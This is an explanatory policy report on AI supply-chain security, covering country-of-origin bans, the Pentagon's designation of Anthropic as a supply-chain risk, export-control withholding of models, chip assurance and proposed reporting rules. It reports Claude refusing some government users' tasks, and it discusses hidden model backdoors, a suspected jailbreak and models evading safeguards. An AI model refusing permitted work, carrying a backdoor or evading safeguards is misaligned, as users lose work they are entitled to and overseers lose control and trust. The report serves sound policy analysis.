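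No army or utility can build everything itself, so it has to decide which suppliers to trust, and whether to trust whoever can give them orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. An auditor might correctly find no backdoor in a Chinese supplier's product, and a month later the state might order the supplier to add one. The supplier could do so through a routine update, without telling its customers.

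Thompson's conclusion is a little too strong for compilers. In 2005 David Wheeler described a check that uses a second, independent compiler to rebuild the suspect one from its source code. If the result differs from the suspect compiler, something is wrong. An attacker could avoid detection only by corrupting both compilers in compatible ways. Large AI models have no equally practical check, because repeating the full training run is so expensive.

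### Banning AI by country

Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act bars the US defence department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and more generally from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, and for military work such as counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 6604 requires the director of national intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. Neither section requires anyone to show that a particular model is unsafe.

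A rule this broad will exclude many safe products. Suppose a ministry can choose from 100 models, 20 of which come from banned countries. Nobody knows how many models contain a deliberate backdoor, but assume that 10% of those 20 do, and 1% of the other 80. The ban then excludes 18 safe models to keep out two unsafe ones, and about one unsafe model remains among the 80 still allowed. If the ministry picks a model at random, the ban lowers the chance of a backdoor from 2.8% to 1%.

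Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how the model is used. If a backdoor in a targeting system would cost $1 billion, the ban prevents $18 million in expected losses, and the ministry could sensibly pay several million dollars more for its second choice. If the model only translates canteen menus and a backdoor would cost $1 million, the ban prevents $18,000 in expected losses.

The ban does not protect against a foreign state compromising an approved supplier. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid a backdoor in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network tools many American agencies used. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the intruders then broke into at least nine federal agencies.

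Enforcing the ban also depends on knowing a model's provenance. A company in Virginia could download a Chinese open-weight model, fine-tune it and sell it under its own name. Unless the contract makes the company prove where its starting weights came from, the purchasing office may never ask whether the ban applies.

### What removing Huawei cost

Bans on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, came after people already depended on its products. Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019 required American agencies to stop buying the company's equipment and, a year later, to stop contracting with companies that used it.

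Removing equipment from private networks took longer. In 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion to help small carriers replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The approved costs were almost $5 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission could at first cover only about 40% of them. Congress did not provide the remaining $3.1 billion until December 2024, and many rural carriers kept using the old equipment in the meantime.

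Britain had first tried inspection, and from 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei funded and staffed with security-cleared employees, examined the company's source code and products under government oversight. Few auditors have had such access to any supplier. Even so, the centre's oversight board reported in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance. The inspectors could not generally confirm that British networks were running the code they had read. They also found poor engineering, which the NCSC did not attribute to Chinese state interference.

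In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, although the inspectors had not reported a deliberate backdoor. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and the NCSC judged that it could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitutes. Ministers expected their decisions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The order left British operators with two main suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia.

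An AI model is easier to replace than a radio mast, but a utility that has fine-tuned a model and connected it to its maintenance system would have to repeat the fine-tuning, integration and testing to replace it. Congress therefore had good reason to ban DeepSeek before defence offices came to rely on it. The ban may become a greater disadvantage if Chinese models keep improving.

Bans based on country of origin also shield domestic companies from competition, which gives those companies a reason to lobby for bans regardless of the security benefit. Courts offer little protection against protectionist bans. Huawei challenged section 889 and lost in February 2020, when a federal judge in Texas held that Congress could decide whose equipment the government would pay for.

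### The designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic for reasons unrelated to foreign ownership. The company is American and had passed the government's usual checks. According to the largely undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

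Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if the company did not, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

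Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that order.

Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, set out the department's grounds in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company's terms amounted to an "operational veto". He also cited Anthropic's hostile statements to the press and questions from one of its executives about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in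 the court record linked those questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

The department relied on two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. section 3252 | 41 U.S.C. section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose acts count** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Which acts count** | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
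| **What the secretary must find** | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| **Court** | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| **Result** | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

The California court read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The court found that the company could not view, alter or shut down a model once it was running on defence systems, and that the department and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

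The judge also found that the department had broken its own procedure. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. The judge concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

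The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered the broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admittedly builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority required no bad motive for "manipulation". The majority also gave little weight to the fact that an installed model cannot change, because the department will need new versions and cannot use AI "trapped in amber". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as covering deceptive acts, so it did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

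The courts also described some of the same events differently. At least one of the episodes in which Claude refused tasks involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. The California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. It also found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

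The section 4713 designation remains in force. It bars Claude from contractors' work on the department's covered systems but not from their other business, as JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in April. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

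### What the designation does for security

The concern behind the department's case was real, because an audit of today's Claude cannot show what Anthropic will train into the next version, and a model that refuses a lawful order in combat could get people killed. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which supports the government, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

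But every AI developer trains its models, and none can fully explain them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, a description that applies equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors. In May the department signed agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Those terms establish what the department may ask the models to do, but they are not evidence that the models will comply or that nobody has planted a backdoor in them.

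The department could also have stopped buying Claude without calling it a security risk. Amodei had offered to help move the department to another supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth wanted a "clean break", because the department would otherwise have had to examine each contractor's use of Claude. A clean break saves officials time but excludes uses that posed no danger. Some contractors may go further than the order requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

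The department has eight other suppliers, so it does not depend on a single company. The greater harm may be that those suppliers become less candid with it. Anthropic had warned that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A buyer needs such warnings, and the *Boyle* decision rewards contractors for giving them. A competitor with the same doubts now has a reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling will make contractors more careful about publicising disputes. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, adds that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk.

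### Holding back a model's release

An attacker can also use a model to break into a utility that never bought it. Auditing the utility's suppliers does not address this risk, so governments have begun to examine models before their release.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). General release usually follows the partner stage, so ordinary customers may wait longer than 30 days (Fenwick, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*).

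The framework is voluntary. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft included a mandatory 90-day review, which Trump rejected on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

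Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power, under export-control rules, to impose a licence requirement. These rules let the department notify a single company by letter that a product needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans.

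The government has not published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026), from a small tracking site, reports that the stated reason was a belief that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. In late June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. Fox Business could not establish why officials had changed their minds (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

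OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a public order. A company has a strong reason to agree to such a request if it knows the Commerce Department can withdraw its product within hours. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

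Delaying the release of a powerful model can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same help. How much time they gain depends on how soon someone else releases a similar model. In AISI's tests, open-weight models trailed the leading models by about seven months. A delay reveals little about whether the model itself is safe to use, because thirty days of cyber testing could easily miss a backdoor.

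The June order was meant to keep two models from foreign nationals, but American customers lost them too. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that the directive arrived on a Friday afternoon and that Fable had gone on wide release only that week, so few customers can have depended on it. If the same order had come a year later, a utility with a Fable agent in its control room could have lost it mid-shift. Keeping a second model tested and ready would reduce that risk, as would the conventional fallback that CISA and its partners recommend.

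For buyers outside the United States, the episode made the argument for banning Chinese AI apply to American suppliers too. Even if a German grid operator had audited Anthropic thoroughly and been satisfied, a foreign government could still have cut off its access to the model overnight. European ministries that worry about this have a reason to prefer open-weight models, including Chinese ones, run on their own servers.

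### Who reviews the officials

Outsiders cannot easily check claims about national security, so officials can use them to win contract disputes, punish critics or protect favoured companies. Safeguards against such misuse vary widely.

| Decision | What officials must show | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by origin | Nothing about the individual product | Courts, on constitutional grounds |
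| Section 4713 designation | Written findings of a supply-chain risk and of the lack of a milder measure | The D.C. Circuit, if the company petitions within 60 days |
| Export-control letter | No public evidence | Courts, mainly on constitutional grounds |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge arbitrary government action. Anthropic therefore had fewer legal options against the June letter than against the designation, although the letter caused all its customers to lose access to its two best models.

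Judicial review of the designation was slow and deferential. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. It ruled on the merits more than six months after Anthropic filed its case, and the exclusion stayed in force throughout. The department can also delay the usual notice to a supplier if it claims urgency. In this case it sent its supporting materials on 19 March, two weeks after the exclusion.

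The same 2018 supply-chain law provides a more careful procedure. It created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that can recommend that the government exclude a supplier. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the council must first assess the risk, consider less intrusive options and notify the company. An official in a contract dispute would therefore have to persuade other agencies, though they could share the administration's political aims. The law firm wrote about the first order under this procedure in October 2025.

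Congress could also require technical evidence, such as a failed test or an intelligence report that judges can read in private. This would have made little difference to the decision on DeepSeek, where the concern is about what the Chinese government might order in future. It would have mattered for Anthropic, because the department had access to the models and named no test they had failed.

### The Trusted Foundry programme

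With chips, the American government has helped to arrange production as well as choosing suppliers. In 2004 the defence department and the National Security Agency contracted with IBM to make sensitive military chips at its American plants. The Trusted Foundry programme later accredited dozens of other companies for work such as design, packaging and testing. A defence agency examined their premises, ownership and security clearances, and the companies had to track the chips as they passed between them.

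The programme gave the armed forces a protected source of custom chips and kept secret designs out of foreign factories. It did not cover ordinary commercial chips, which make up most of the chips in military equipment. In 2012 a Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Accreditation also offered limited protection against a cleared employee altering a design.

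The US Department of Defense depended on IBM alone for the most advanced chips. In 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, $1.5 billion to take over its chip business, and the department had to make new arrangements for the same plants. Three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next generation of chips. The department accounts for about 1% of world demand, too little to change such a decision. The best AI chips now come largely from TSMC in Taiwan, so an army that used only trusted American foundries would have to run its models on much slower hardware.

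From about 2019, department officials argued that they should assume any factory might be compromised and measure the chips instead. Under this approach, called quantifiable assurance, engineers collect data at each stage of design and production, test the finished chips electrically and compare samples with the original design.

Endres Puschner and colleagues tried the last of these steps in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, so that the files no longer matched the chips. The other photographed the circuits with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the files. It found 37 of the changes, with about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit elements. The three it missed were all in the most modern type of chip, which was still several generations behind current AI chips. The examination destroys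 the sample, and the buyer needs the correct design, which companies rarely share for commercial processors.

The department also still pays for controlled production. In 2023 it gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, and a year later it awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make chips in a secure American facility. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, paid for partly with that award. This makes the government one of Intel's largest shareholders while its officials judge whether Intel's chips are secure.

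### Assessing the models the Pentagon buys

AI models are harder to measure than chips because no blueprint shows what the correct weights would be. The department has to test how a model behaves and ask how the developer made it. Besides the security provisions in sections 1512 and 1513, the fiscal 2026 defence act creates a team from across the department to do this consistently (section 1533). The Congressional Research Service reports that the team will set standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that worked to keep section 1533 in the act, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the section covers models already in use as well as future purchases, with more demanding assessments for riskier uses.

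The team could give the secretary better grounds for excluding or keeping a model. If the team had already tested Claude on realistic military tasks, both courts would have had evidence of how often the model refused. But the team works for the buyer and reports to the same secretary, so its findings would be more credible if Congress or an outside body could see them.

A Senate bill would also require suppliers to report regularly. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would cover companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more. The four contracts the department announced with frontier developers in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each.

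The department would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to model weights and training, and any past theft, sabotage or evasion of safeguards by a model. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious model flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of realising that they mattered.

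These deadlines suit AI much better than a self-assessment every three years, and the reports would cover behaviour that CMMC does not. The bill also provides for voluntary guidance on insider threats, as does an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June. But the department would rely mainly on what companies say about themselves. The 72-hour deadline starts only when a company discovers a theft, so a company that searches less carefully has less to report.

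The companies would also be reporting to the official who can designate them as a risk. A developer that discloses a model's attempt to evade its safeguards could give the secretary grounds to exclude it, while a competitor that never looked for such behaviour keeps its contract. Congress could reduce this problem by barring the department from designating a company solely for a flaw it promptly reported and repaired, and by having government testers check companies that report nothing.
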